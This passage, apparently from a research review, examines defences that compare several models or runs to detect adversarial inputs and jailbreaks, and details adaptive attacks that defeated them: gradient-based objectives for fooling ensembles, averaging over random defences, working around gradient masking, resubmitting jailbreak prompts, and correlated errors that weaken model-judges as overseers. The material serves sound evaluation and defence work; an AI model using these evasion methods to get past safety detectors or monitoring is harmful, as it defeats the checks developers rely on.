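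*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) instead adds noise to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. The noise can disrupt the attack enough to restore the refusal that the attack had suppressed. Like AttriGuard, the method treats disagreement between runs as a warning. Here, that means the model refuses with the noise but was ready to comply without it. As with the altered image classifiers, the method relies on the attack having only just pushed the input across a decision boundary.

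An unmodified model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses each word partly at random. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) measured how much checking only one answer underestimates jailbreaks. They gave a standard set of harmful requests to models such as distilgpt2 and the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, collected up to five answers per prompt, and counted a jailbreak if any answer was harmful. The measured jailbreak rate rose with the number of answers, with most of the increase coming by about the third.

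If each answer to a prompt has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 5%, this gives 5% with one answer, 14% with three and 23% with five. If every prompt had the same small p, the rate would still be rising almost linearly at the fifth answer. The flattening that Luo and Gowda report therefore suggests that some prompts succeed often and many almost never do.

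Luo and Gowda's study is mainly about auditing a model before release. They labelled answers with simple automatic rules, and their models were far smaller than those behind commercial assistants. But the result applies to defences too, because a user who gets a refusal can submit the same prompt again. A defender can also treat a mixture of refusals and compliant answers as a warning, and Luo and Gowda include a detector for this inconsistency. The detector can't help when a jailbreak works every time, because all the runs then fail together and their answers agree.

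Retrieval systems, which answer questions from a set of documents, allow a more isolated comparison because they can compute an answer from each document separately and then combine the answers, a design that permits proofs.

### Training the model to match its undisturbed answer

A developer can also make the comparison during training and then run the model only once per input. Alex Irpan and colleagues studied this in 2025 under the name consistency training. They record the model's answer to a plain prompt. Then they add manipulative wording to the prompt, such as a jailbreak story or a remark that shows which answer the user hopes for, and train the model to respond as it did to the plain prompt. One version trains the model to produce the same words, and another trains it to have nearly the same internal activity when it reads the two prompts.

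They reported that both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with users' mistaken opinions, and that training on the words worked better against jailbreaks. The current model produces the target answers, so developers don't need to write ideal responses, which can become outdated as the model or its rules change.

A model trained for consistency needs no second run and adds no delay, but it also doesn't alert the operator to an attack. When AttriGuard blocks a call, the operator has a record of what the agent proposed and which text it had read. If a new kind of manipulation succeeds against a model trained for consistency, the operator has no such record. The training also uses the model's answer to the plain request as its target, so if the model answers a harmful request stated plainly, it learns to answer the disguised version too.

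## Tests by attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that a developer compares several models will look for an input on which they all give the same wrong answer. Researchers who searched for such inputs defeated several image defences, though they had to change the images more to defeat some of them.

### What the attacker optimises

The Carlini–Wagner attack, which several developers used as a fixed attack, needs only a small addition to become an adaptive one. It works with a network's raw scores for the labels, before the network turns them into probabilities. Let s_t be the score of the label the attacker wants, and s_other the highest score of any other label. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measure how far a changed picture x′ is from fooling a network g by

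ℓ(g, x′) = max(s_other − s_t, −κ).

If "bus" scores 6 and the attacker's label, "crocodile", scores 4, ℓ is 2. It reaches zero when the scores are equal and keeps falling until "crocodile" leads by κ. A larger κ makes the search move the picture further past the decision boundary.

Against a comparison defence, the attacker wants a single change δ that works on the deployed network f and, on average, on its neighbours f₁ to f_K. The quantity to minimise is then

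‖δ‖² + c [ℓ(f, x + δ) + (1/K) Σ ℓ(fⱼ, x + δ)].

The first term keeps the change small, and c sets the weight of success against the size of the change. The floor at −κ also helps the attacker. Once "crocodile" leads by κ in a neighbour's output, increasing that lead gains nothing, so the search concentrates on the neighbours that still output "bus".

The attacker finds δ with the same calculus that developers use in training. A developer computes how each weight affects the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged, computes how each pixel affects the objective, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most improves it, and repeats the process. In a common variant, projected gradient descent, the attacker fixes the budget in advance and minimises only the part in brackets. After each step, if a colour value differs from the original by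 more than the limit, say 8, the program moves it back to the limit.

An attack can succeed even if some copies don't give the attacker's label. In the earlier example of a sequential test, the suspicion score tends to rise only when more than about 14.5% of the copies disagree with the deployed network, so with 200 copies the attacker needs about 171 to answer "crocodile". A majority vote is easier to beat, since 101 are enough.

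### Why random choices don't hide the target

Some defences choose their neighbours at random for each input, so the attacker can't know which ones will judge the picture. But an attacker who knows how the defence chooses can make similar choices. If f_r is the network that results from the random choice r, the attacker minimises the average of ℓ over all possible choices and estimates its gradient from n of them:

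∇E[ℓ(f_r, x′)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(f_rᵢ, x′).

In expectation over transformation, the attacker averages the gradients from n random draws. The random parts of the gradients mostly cancel out, and the remaining noise is divided by the square root of n, so 100 draws leave a tenth of the noise of a single draw. The attacker can then test the finished picture on fresh draws. If it fools 98% of them, it should also fool about 98% of the defender's draws, because both come from the same distribution.

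An attack on a randomised defence can succeed or fail depending on when the attacker averages over the randomness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked 13 published defences, including mixup inference, which blends each picture with randomly chosen others and averages the network's scores for the blends. Its developers had tried an adaptive attack that averaged several finished adversarial pictures, but accuracy stayed at about 57% because the randomness had already misdirected the search that produced each picture. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends at every step of the search, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

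Randomness can even help an attacker who can try repeatedly. Another of the 13 defences misclassified unaltered pictures in 5–10% of runs, so anyone could submit the same picture until it was misclassified. At 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%.

### Gradient masking and the signs of it

An attack that follows gradients can fail even when there is an adversarial input nearby, because the gradients don't lead towards it. This is called gradient masking, and it has several causes. One is rounding, which EMPIR uses. Another is a very confident network, whose probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that small changes to the picture hardly affect them, so the gradients are close to zero. Random choices and rules that take a median or a maximum make the loss uneven, and the search gets stuck in a local minimum.

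An attacker who suspects gradient masking can replace the part of the defence that causes it with a smooth substitute, build the attack on that version and then try it on the real defence. The attacker can also average the gradients at many nearby points. Tramèr and colleagues did this, using 20,000 points for each step, against a defence that deliberately makes a network's output change in sudden jumps. Its accuracy under attack fell from the 50% its developers had reported to 0.16%.

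Readers of a developer's results can often recognise masking from the published figures:

- **Accuracy survives an absurd budget.** If every pixel may change by half its range, the attacker can turn all pictures the same grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. A higher accuracy than that means the search failed.
- **A weaker attack does as well as a stronger one.** One large step should not beat many small ones, and an attack that ignores the defence should not match one adapted to it.
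- **Extra effort keeps paying off.** If more steps or new starting points still lower the accuracy, the published search stopped too early.
- **An attack on a simplified version works better than a direct attack.** The part that the attacker removed was then obstructing the search.

Nicholas Carlini showed an extreme case in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. When he ran the developers' own attack on a defence published at a leading security conference, the network's accuracy rose from 92% to 100% on the sample he used. He then changed one character in the code so that the attack stepped in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

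Roland Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more systematic check. The tester retrains the last layer of the defended network so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial input within the budget, then runs the attack from the original evaluation. If the attack fails to find these inputs, its failure against the real defence is only weak evidence that the defence works.

### Combinations of weak defences

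In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. The attacker knew the defence and the networks, including their weights. The researchers drew 100 test pictures from each dataset, kept those the network classified correctly, and measured how much they had to change each one to get past the defence.

One of their targets, feature squeezing, uses a single network to classify the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It flags the picture if the probabilities for any two of the three differ too much. Its developers had reported that a simplified version distinguished pictures altered by fixed Carlini–Wagner attacks from ordinary ones with 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10.

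The adaptive attack followed the gradients for the original and the smoothed picture together. Reducing the number of colours is a form of rounding, so He and colleagues left that copy out of the gradient but included it when checking whether a candidate would raise an alarm. The attack succeeded on every picture. On CIFAR-10, the three versions disagreed less on average for attacked photographs (0.168) than for unaltered ones (0.225), so a stricter threshold would have flagged the unaltered ones first.

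A second target combined a general classifier for all ten digits with specialists that each knew only some of them. Its developers expected that no attacker could fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once. He et al. summed the attack objective over all these networks and again succeeded on every picture, making every relevant network give a randomly chosen target label. The defence treats such joint failures as the most trustworthy kind of input.

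For the third target, they combined three unrelated detectors and flagged an input if any of them did. An attack on all three needed a change 60% larger than an attack on the undefended network, but people still couldn't see it. The change could stay this small partly because pictures built to get past either of two detectors trained on attacked pictures also got past the third, Feinman and colleagues' density measure, more than 90% of the time.

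The next table gives the average length of the changes, with the results for dropout from Carlini and Wagner.

| Defence | Pictures | Change needed without defence | Change needed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| General classifier with specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three joined detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
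| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.22 | 1.1 |

A change of length 0.601, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, alters each colour value by about 3 out of 255. On MNIST, an evenly spread change of length 4.76 alters each pixel by 17% of its range. He and colleagues call the MNIST change very small, but Carlini and Wagner thought people begin to notice changes to these digits at a length of 3.81. Feature squeezing may therefore have some value for digits.

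The 81% increase for the specialists probably overstates what they contributed. The attack on them aimed at a chosen label, while the figure of 1.38 appears to come from an easier attack that accepted any wrong label. For attacks with a chosen label, Carlini and Wagner needed a length of 2.05 on a similar undefended network.

### How much dropout costs the attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the developer trained it but not the resulting weights. The fully informed attacker got past all ten. Five detectors didn't force the attacker to make larger changes to the image, three forced slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple images.

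Feinman and colleagues' dropout method performed best among the detectors. It caught 75% of the adversarial images made by the fixed Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

The first adaptive attack on the detector failed. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh label, whose score rose with the measured uncertainty, and looked for pictures that avoided this label. The detector still caught 60% of them. The uncertainty measure uses probabilities, which vary in size far more than raw scores do, so no single value of c balanced the two parts of the objective well. Testers who stopped here would have concluded that the defence withstood an adaptive attack.

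They then left the uncertainty measure out of the objective, because a picture that gets the attacker's label from nearly every dropout copy of the model automatically has low uncertainty. They drew a set of these copies, summed ℓ over them using the raw scores, and fooled the defence with 98% of pictures.

Fooling the dropout defence took a change 1.8 times as long on MNIST, which was nearly large enough for people to notice. On CIFAR-10 the change was five times as long, but people couldn't see it because it came to about 5 out of 255 per colour value. A picture that works on nearly all dropout copies has to work on networks the attacker hasn't seen, so making one is about as hard as building an attack that transfers. Keeping the network secret therefore adds little protection. When Carlini and Wagner built attacks on one network and tried them on another trained on different pictures,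 90% succeeded on MNIST, and making the change 15% longer raised this to 98%.

Carlini and Wagner called the dropout-based detector the only one of the ten defences that they hadn't completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work. They added that a randomised detector might work if developers could prevent attacks from transferring between networks.

Feinman and colleagues' density measure did worse. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack moved images into denser regions 80% of the time, even though it was not designed to evade the detector.

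### Ensembles trained to differ

By 2020, nearly all defence papers at the main conferences included some adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 of these defences and got past all of them, often with simpler attacks than the developers had used. Three of the 13 were ensembles, which they attacked on CIFAR-10 images with full knowledge of the weights.

Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% accuracy for the first defence, adaptive diversity promoting, when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 1% of its range, or about 2.5 out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the attacks behind this figure took only ten steps. They also found it odd that, when larger changes were allowed, the ensemble was more accurate than an adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8%).

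The attackers started with the developers' own program and weights. Accuracy fell to 26% when they tripled the step size, 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% after three attempts per picture. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture, which the ensemble already misclassifies, and moves along the decision boundary back towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%. Since the developers' own kind of attack had already reduced accuracy to 7%, most of the reported robustness had come from stopping the search too soon.

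The second ensemble, by Verma and Swami, uses error-correcting codes, a technique from telecommunications. Each network makes a yes-or-no classification of the picture, such as whether it shows one of five particular classes. Every class has its own pattern of yeses and noes, and the ensemble predicts the class whose pattern is closest to the networks' outputs. A few wrong outputs should therefore not change the prediction.

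Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy when pixels could change by the usual limit of 8 out of 255, and nearly 40% when they could change by half their range, which is impossible for a real defence. Accuracy appeared this high because the program squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps and attacked the raw outputs, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They reduced it to below 5% by aiming at each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five starting points for each.

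This result concerned one version of the idea. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, changed the architecture, promoted diversity among the networks and tested the resulting ensembles with adaptive attacks. They report that these ensembles resist such attacks better than ordinary ones, and that a form of adversarial training designed for them helps further. In their view, most ensemble defences remain vulnerable.

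EMPIR, the third ensemble, takes a majority vote among one full-precision network and two low-precision ones. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the average. An attack only needs to fool two of the three networks, so the average is not quite the right target, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% with changes limited to 8 out of 255. EMPIR's developers had reported 13.5% accuracy with a limit about three times as large.

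Tests with transfer attacks, which are built on a different network, could not have revealed these failures. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

### Detectors that rely on instability

Wang and colleagues tested model mutation testing only with fixed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked two detectors based on the same assumption, that attacked pictures are unstable, but these detectors disturb the picture instead of the network.

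The first, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to the picture and checks whether the scores shift towards another label. Its reported detection rate was 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attackers worked out that the detector catches ordinary attacks because they stop too close to the decision boundary or go too far past it. An attack that maximises the error makes the network abnormally confident, and noise then lowers that confidence by a suspicious amount. The developers had already tried averaging such an attack over the noise, but the detector still caught most of the pictures.

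An attacker needs a picture that is as stable and as confident as an ordinary one. To turn a bus into a crocodile, Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary photograph of a crocodile, recorded the network's scores Z for all ten labels, and changed the bus until its scores matched. They minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_crocodile)‖².

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked pictures, or 10% in a stronger version with ten kinds of noise. When the attackers also averaged their objective over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacked pictures, though it still flagged some ordinary ones.

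The second detector, by Hu and colleagues, is meant to block this escape. It requires that a picture be stable under noise and that a short attack be able to change its label, as it can for ordinary pictures. The attackers first built an adversarial picture that the model misclassified with high confidence. They then used a binary search along the straight line back to the original to find a point far enough from the decision boundary to withstand noise but close enough for a short attack to change its label.

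These results make it likely that an adaptive attacker could also evade a defence that alters the model's weights, since the attacker can easily produce hundreds of altered copies and average over them. Feinman and colleagues' finding on CIFAR-10 also supports this, because an attack that continued past the decision boundary rarely raised dropout uncertainty. It is harder to predict how much larger the attacker's change to the input would have to be. Carlini and Wagner measured a fivefold increase against dropout, but mutation testing may force a smaller one, because gently altered copies differ less from the original than dropout copies do.

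A defence that hides part of the input also failed in a test on speech. The defence, by Yang and colleagues, transcribes a whole recording and then only its beginning, and raises an alarm if the second transcript doesn't match the start of the first. Tramèr and colleagues altered recordings so that the whole was transcribed as a sentence they had chosen, and the first quarter, half and three-quarters were each transcribed as the matching part of that sentence. They succeeded every time, even when the defence chose the cutting point at random. Evading the defence raised the typical largest change to the sound wave from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

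### The re-evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported good results against AutoAttack. They also gave a second sign that their defence was robust. When they let an attack change a picture without limit, the changes formed recognisable features of the target class. Zhang and colleagues tested the defence with an attacker who knew the network and its random steps, using the usual maximum change of 8 out of 255.

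They first looked for masking by plotting the network's error around a picture. The surface was full of spikes, but it became much smoother when they fixed the random choices. They then applied Zimmermann and colleagues' check, which ensures that adversarial inputs exist and tests whether an attack can find them. The original attack found only 60% of them.

The developers had not released their largest models, so Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the public code. They measured accuracy on 100 test images and averaged the results over ten runs.

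| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over the random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different objective | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

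The fourth row is the most informative about comparing layers. Under the CrossMax rule, only a few layers determine the answer for a given picture. A tiny change to the picture can change which layers those are, making the gradient jump. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a plain average and built their attack on that version. Most of the resulting pictures also fooled the real defence. The layers had seemed to fail on different inputs when each attack targeted only one of them, but a single change to a picture could fool enough of them together.

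Under this attack, accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10, about the level of guessing among ten classes. It fell to 14% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, so the defence kept some resistance to the attack on that dataset. The test did not include the larger models or those with added adversarial training.

#### The error in the first attack

These figures replace the lower accuracies in the first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024), which were 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. A mistake in the program had let the attack exceed its budget. The attack ran in several rounds, and the program limited the change in each round to 8 out of 255, but measured it from the previous round's picture instead of the original.

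Fort (2025) found the mistake when he couldn't reproduce the results, as he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He ran the attackers' program and measured changes of about 8, 16, 24 and 31 after the first four rounds. With up to 20 rounds, the limit could in principle reach 160, and in one picture he shows, the change was 83 and plainly visible. Zhang and colleagues put the excess at ten times the budget. They acknowledged the error and published corrected results in February 2025. The figures for the earlier stages of the attack, down to 27.5% and 19.5%, are the same in both versions because the mistake affected only the final rounds.

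Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger network and an attack that stayed within the budget. Unless the true figure is far above 20%, even this is well below the 46.29% that he and Lakshminarayanan had reported for one network with its layers combined.

His other objection is that some successful attacks may not be errors. At a lecture, he showed an audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. Most people gave the same answers as the network, seeing a road where the original showed a house and a mountain where it showed the sea. If a change of 8 out of 255 alters what people see, the network's answer should change too. But two small, blurry pictures and a short list of options are weak evidence that this happens often. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their own adversarial pictures resembled the target class and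 others didn't.

The episode shows that attack evaluations need checking too. A defence looks stronger than it is if its developers test it with a weak attack, and weaker than it is if attackers exceed the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues now recommend building and saving the adversarial pictures with one program, then using a separate program to compare them with the originals and run them through the unmodified defence, a check that would have caught this mistake at once.

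### Why language models are harder to test

In his talk, about four years after AutoAttack appeared in 2020, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he thought nobody knew how to do this for a language model. One difficulty is writing the objective as a formula, which is easy for "the network answers crocodile" but not for "the model never explains how to build a bomb". Another is that an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace one word with another, so gradients are a poor guide for text. He granted that text might be easier to defend, because it offers far fewer possible changes than an image, but he worried that developers would not be able to tell whether they had succeeded.

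A failed attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence that the defence works than a failed attack on an image classifier. Automated search has improved since then. For example, AttriGuard's developers adapted a search method from Nasr and colleagues, and their version got past MELON in most cases, although template attacks had rarely succeeded. The developers were promoting a rival defence, but a successful attack is easy to verify.

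The same search rarely succeeded against AttriGuard itself. But here the testers had an incentive for the search to fail, and the low success rate might reflect either a strong defence or a search better suited to attacking other defences. AgentSentry's developers ran no such search, so their tests are even weaker evidence.

### What counts as a serious test

Feature squeezing, adaptive diversity promoting, EMPIR, the original error-correcting ensemble and the public version of Ensemble everything everywhere all failed against outsiders who adapted their attacks. Dropout uncertainty also failed, though it was harder to defeat. For other defences, the published support comes from their developers' own attacks. Wang and colleagues never attacked their altered copies as a group, and Hsu and colleagues didn't attack all ten of their image classifiers together. Meng and colleagues did attack the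 whole of ATHENA, but their search was too crude to establish how small a change would have been enough. These experiments leave open whether the defences are secure.

Drawing on the recommendations of Carlini and Wagner, Tramèr and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, a sound test of a comparison defence needs the following:

- **A fully informed attacker.** The attacker knows the deployed model, the way the defence obtains its neighbours, the rule for comparing them and the threshold for an alarm. The developer may keep only the random draws secret, and judges the finished inputs with fresh ones.
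- **An objective that matches success.** Any improvement in the objective should bring the attacker closer to getting the wrong answer accepted. An attacker who has to fool two networks out of three shouldn't waste budget on the third.
- **A search that has finished.** The tester increases the number of steps, draws and starting points until accuracy stops falling, and tries at least one attack of a quite different kind.
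- **Checks for masking.** These include attacks on a simplified version, a search that uses only the model's answers, and a graph that shows accuracy falling to zero as the budget grows.
- **False alarms alongside detections.** Carlini and Wagner ask for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Where attacks are rare, even that is too lenient.
- **A fair baseline.** The tester attacks the undefended model, and preferably an adversarially trained one, with the same budget, so that readers can see what the comparison itself contributes.
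- **Harder data than handwritten digits.** Several defences that seemed to work on MNIST did nothing on CIFAR-10.
- **Public code and models.** Seven of the ten defences that Carlini and Wagner studied came without code, and the strongest versions of Ensemble everything everywhere remain untested for the same reason.

Failed attacks can't prove that no better attack exists, so testers have to judge when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, attacked a defence that uses adversarially trained detectors and reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence and the attack were both simple, and nothing in the defence seemed likely to mask gradients. They concluded that the defence's true accuracy under attack was probably close to 37%.

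## Measurements of how often different models fail on the same input

Suppose two models each give a wrong answer on a share p of inputs, and r is the correlation between their failures. Both then fail on a share

p² + r p(1 − p)

of inputs. The first term is the overlap that chance alone produces, and the second is the overlap that common weaknesses add. With p at 10%, both models fail on 1% of inputs when r is 0 and on 6.4% when r is 0.6. A developer who uses the second model to check the first cares mainly about the inputs that the first gets wrong. The second also gets p + r(1 − p) of those wrong, which is 10% when r is 0 and 64% when r is 0.6.

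Suppose each of ten models has a 10% chance of failing on any input. On 60% of inputs, a common cause makes them all succeed or fail together, and on the other 40% they fail independently. The failures of any two models then have a correlation of 0.6, and all ten models fail on just over 6% of inputs. If the models were fully independent, all ten would fail on only one input in ten billion.

The formula also counts inputs on which the two models give different wrong answers, which a detector would still flag.

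### Why an attacker makes these rates too hopeful

The formula applies to inputs drawn at random, but an attacker looks for joint failures on purpose. Suppose the attacker can produce many variants of an input and try them on copies of both models. If 1% of the variants fool both, 300 tries give a 95% chance of finding one that does. If 6.4% fool both, 46 tries are enough. Removing the correlation therefore adds about 250 tries to the attack, which a computer can make in seconds.

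Random tries are also the slowest way to search. The attacks on ensembles described earlier followed the models' gradients instead, so odds as low as one in ten billion give little protection against them.

Measurements of shared errors on ordinary inputs give the most optimistic estimate of how rarely two models fail together. Transfer tests are more demanding because their inputs are built to fool at least one of the models. But an attacker who knows both models can always do at least as well as one who knows only the first, so a transfer rate is a lower limit on how often an attacker could fool both.

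### Transfer between image classifiers

Researchers have known since 2014 that adversarial pictures transfer between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on separate samples of pictures.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested the earlier explanation that different networks learn the same fine patterns because these help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture. The shape of a dog's ears may be robustly useful. Other features are useful but fragile, so a change too small for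 people to see can make them indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network has no reason to avoid fragile features.

To test this, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. They took a picture, such as a dog, and chose another label, such as "cat".
2. They changed the picture slightly, until a standard network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
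3. They put the changed picture into a new training set with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

The new network was trained only on pictures that a person would call mislabelled, except where a label was right by chance. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the network should have learned nothing useful.

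| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. With random labels, the attack might have added a faint trace of a real cat's shape, and another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. In the last row, every dog image was labelled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have relied on the fragile features, the only ones that pointed to the right answer in both sets.

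Ilyas and colleagues then connected this to transfer. They used ResNet-50 to make a training set of the last kind and trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture then did on ordinary pictures, the more often adversarial pictures built against ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that transfer depends on how much two networks learn the same fragile features.

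In the reverse experiment, they made a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that stayed fairly accurate under attack. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on the training data as well as the network.

#### Inputs that exploit a single model

Preetum Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 that some adversarial examples are "just bugs, too". He built adversarial changes designed not to transfer between networks, and a network trained on pictures with those changes did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. The changes exploited a fault in one network and carried no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such inputs exist, and say their own results show only that fragile features are one source of adversarial examples. They read Nakkiran's result as support for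 their account of transfer, because the changes that didn't transfer were also the ones a network learned nothing from.

In a comparison defence, a retrained neighbour should catch an input that exploits a fault of the deployed model alone, and an attacker who ignores the defence may well produce such an input. But an adaptive attacker can and will choose changes to features that the neighbour has also learned. If enough inputs of this kind exist, it hardly matters how many others the neighbour would catch.

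Researchers still disagree about the causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another explanation, that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. A defender can measure transfer without knowing which explanation is right.

### Shared errors of language models

A rival company's model might be a good one to compare against, because companies train language models on different text, with different architectures and methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public rankings, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Both rankings use multiple-choice questions on many subjects. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

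| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer expected from random choice | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer measured, average pair | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

When both models in an average pair on HELM fail on a question, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so they disagree, as the detector needs them to, on only 40% of those questions. This 60% is not the r of the opening formula, because it doesn't measure how often both models fail.

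Some pairs gave the same wrong answer far more often. Text-unicorn (from Google) and palmyra-x-v3 (from the company Writer) were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on about four of roughly 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A developer who picked them because they came from different companies would have had two nearly identical models.

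Comparing agreement with random choice can make two models look more alike than they are. Multiple-choice tests include wrong answers that look right, and two models may choose the same one without being alike in any deeper way. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the true answer and the measure will count it as a shared error. These effects may account for part of the agreement, but they can hardly explain a pair like the one above.

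#### Whether stronger models share more errors

Kim and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to their agreement on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture added 7.6. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by 5 points. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while the same difference in accuracy added about 13.5.

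Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the chance that the two models choose the same answer if each chooses according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. c_exp is the same chance for two unrelated models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real models do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 70%. Then c_exp is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If c_obs is 0.76, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Unrelated models score 0 and identical, fully confident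 ones score 1.

One study measured how similar the errors of 130 models were on two sets of difficult questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers, so that related models from one company could not produce the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that companies deploy. A preliminary check suggested that switching to Mamba, an architecture unlike the one behind most language models, may not be enough to make errors differ.

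In both studies, stronger models shared more of their errors. The models all date from before mid-2025, so the studies can't show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger systems released since. Joint failures can still become rarer if each model makes fewer errors overall. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and the second repeats half of the first one's errors. Joint failures then make up 10% of all questions. If two newer models are each wrong on 5% and the second repeats 80% of the first one's errors, joint failures make up only 4%. The newer pair is safer on ordinary questions, but comparing the two models catches only a fifth of the first model's errors instead of half.

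#### What agreement does to a check

Developers already use one language model to judge another's answers, which is effectively a comparison defence. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that mark an answer correct when it matches their own. These judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared errors as correct. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

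Judges that grade answers without comparing them show a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

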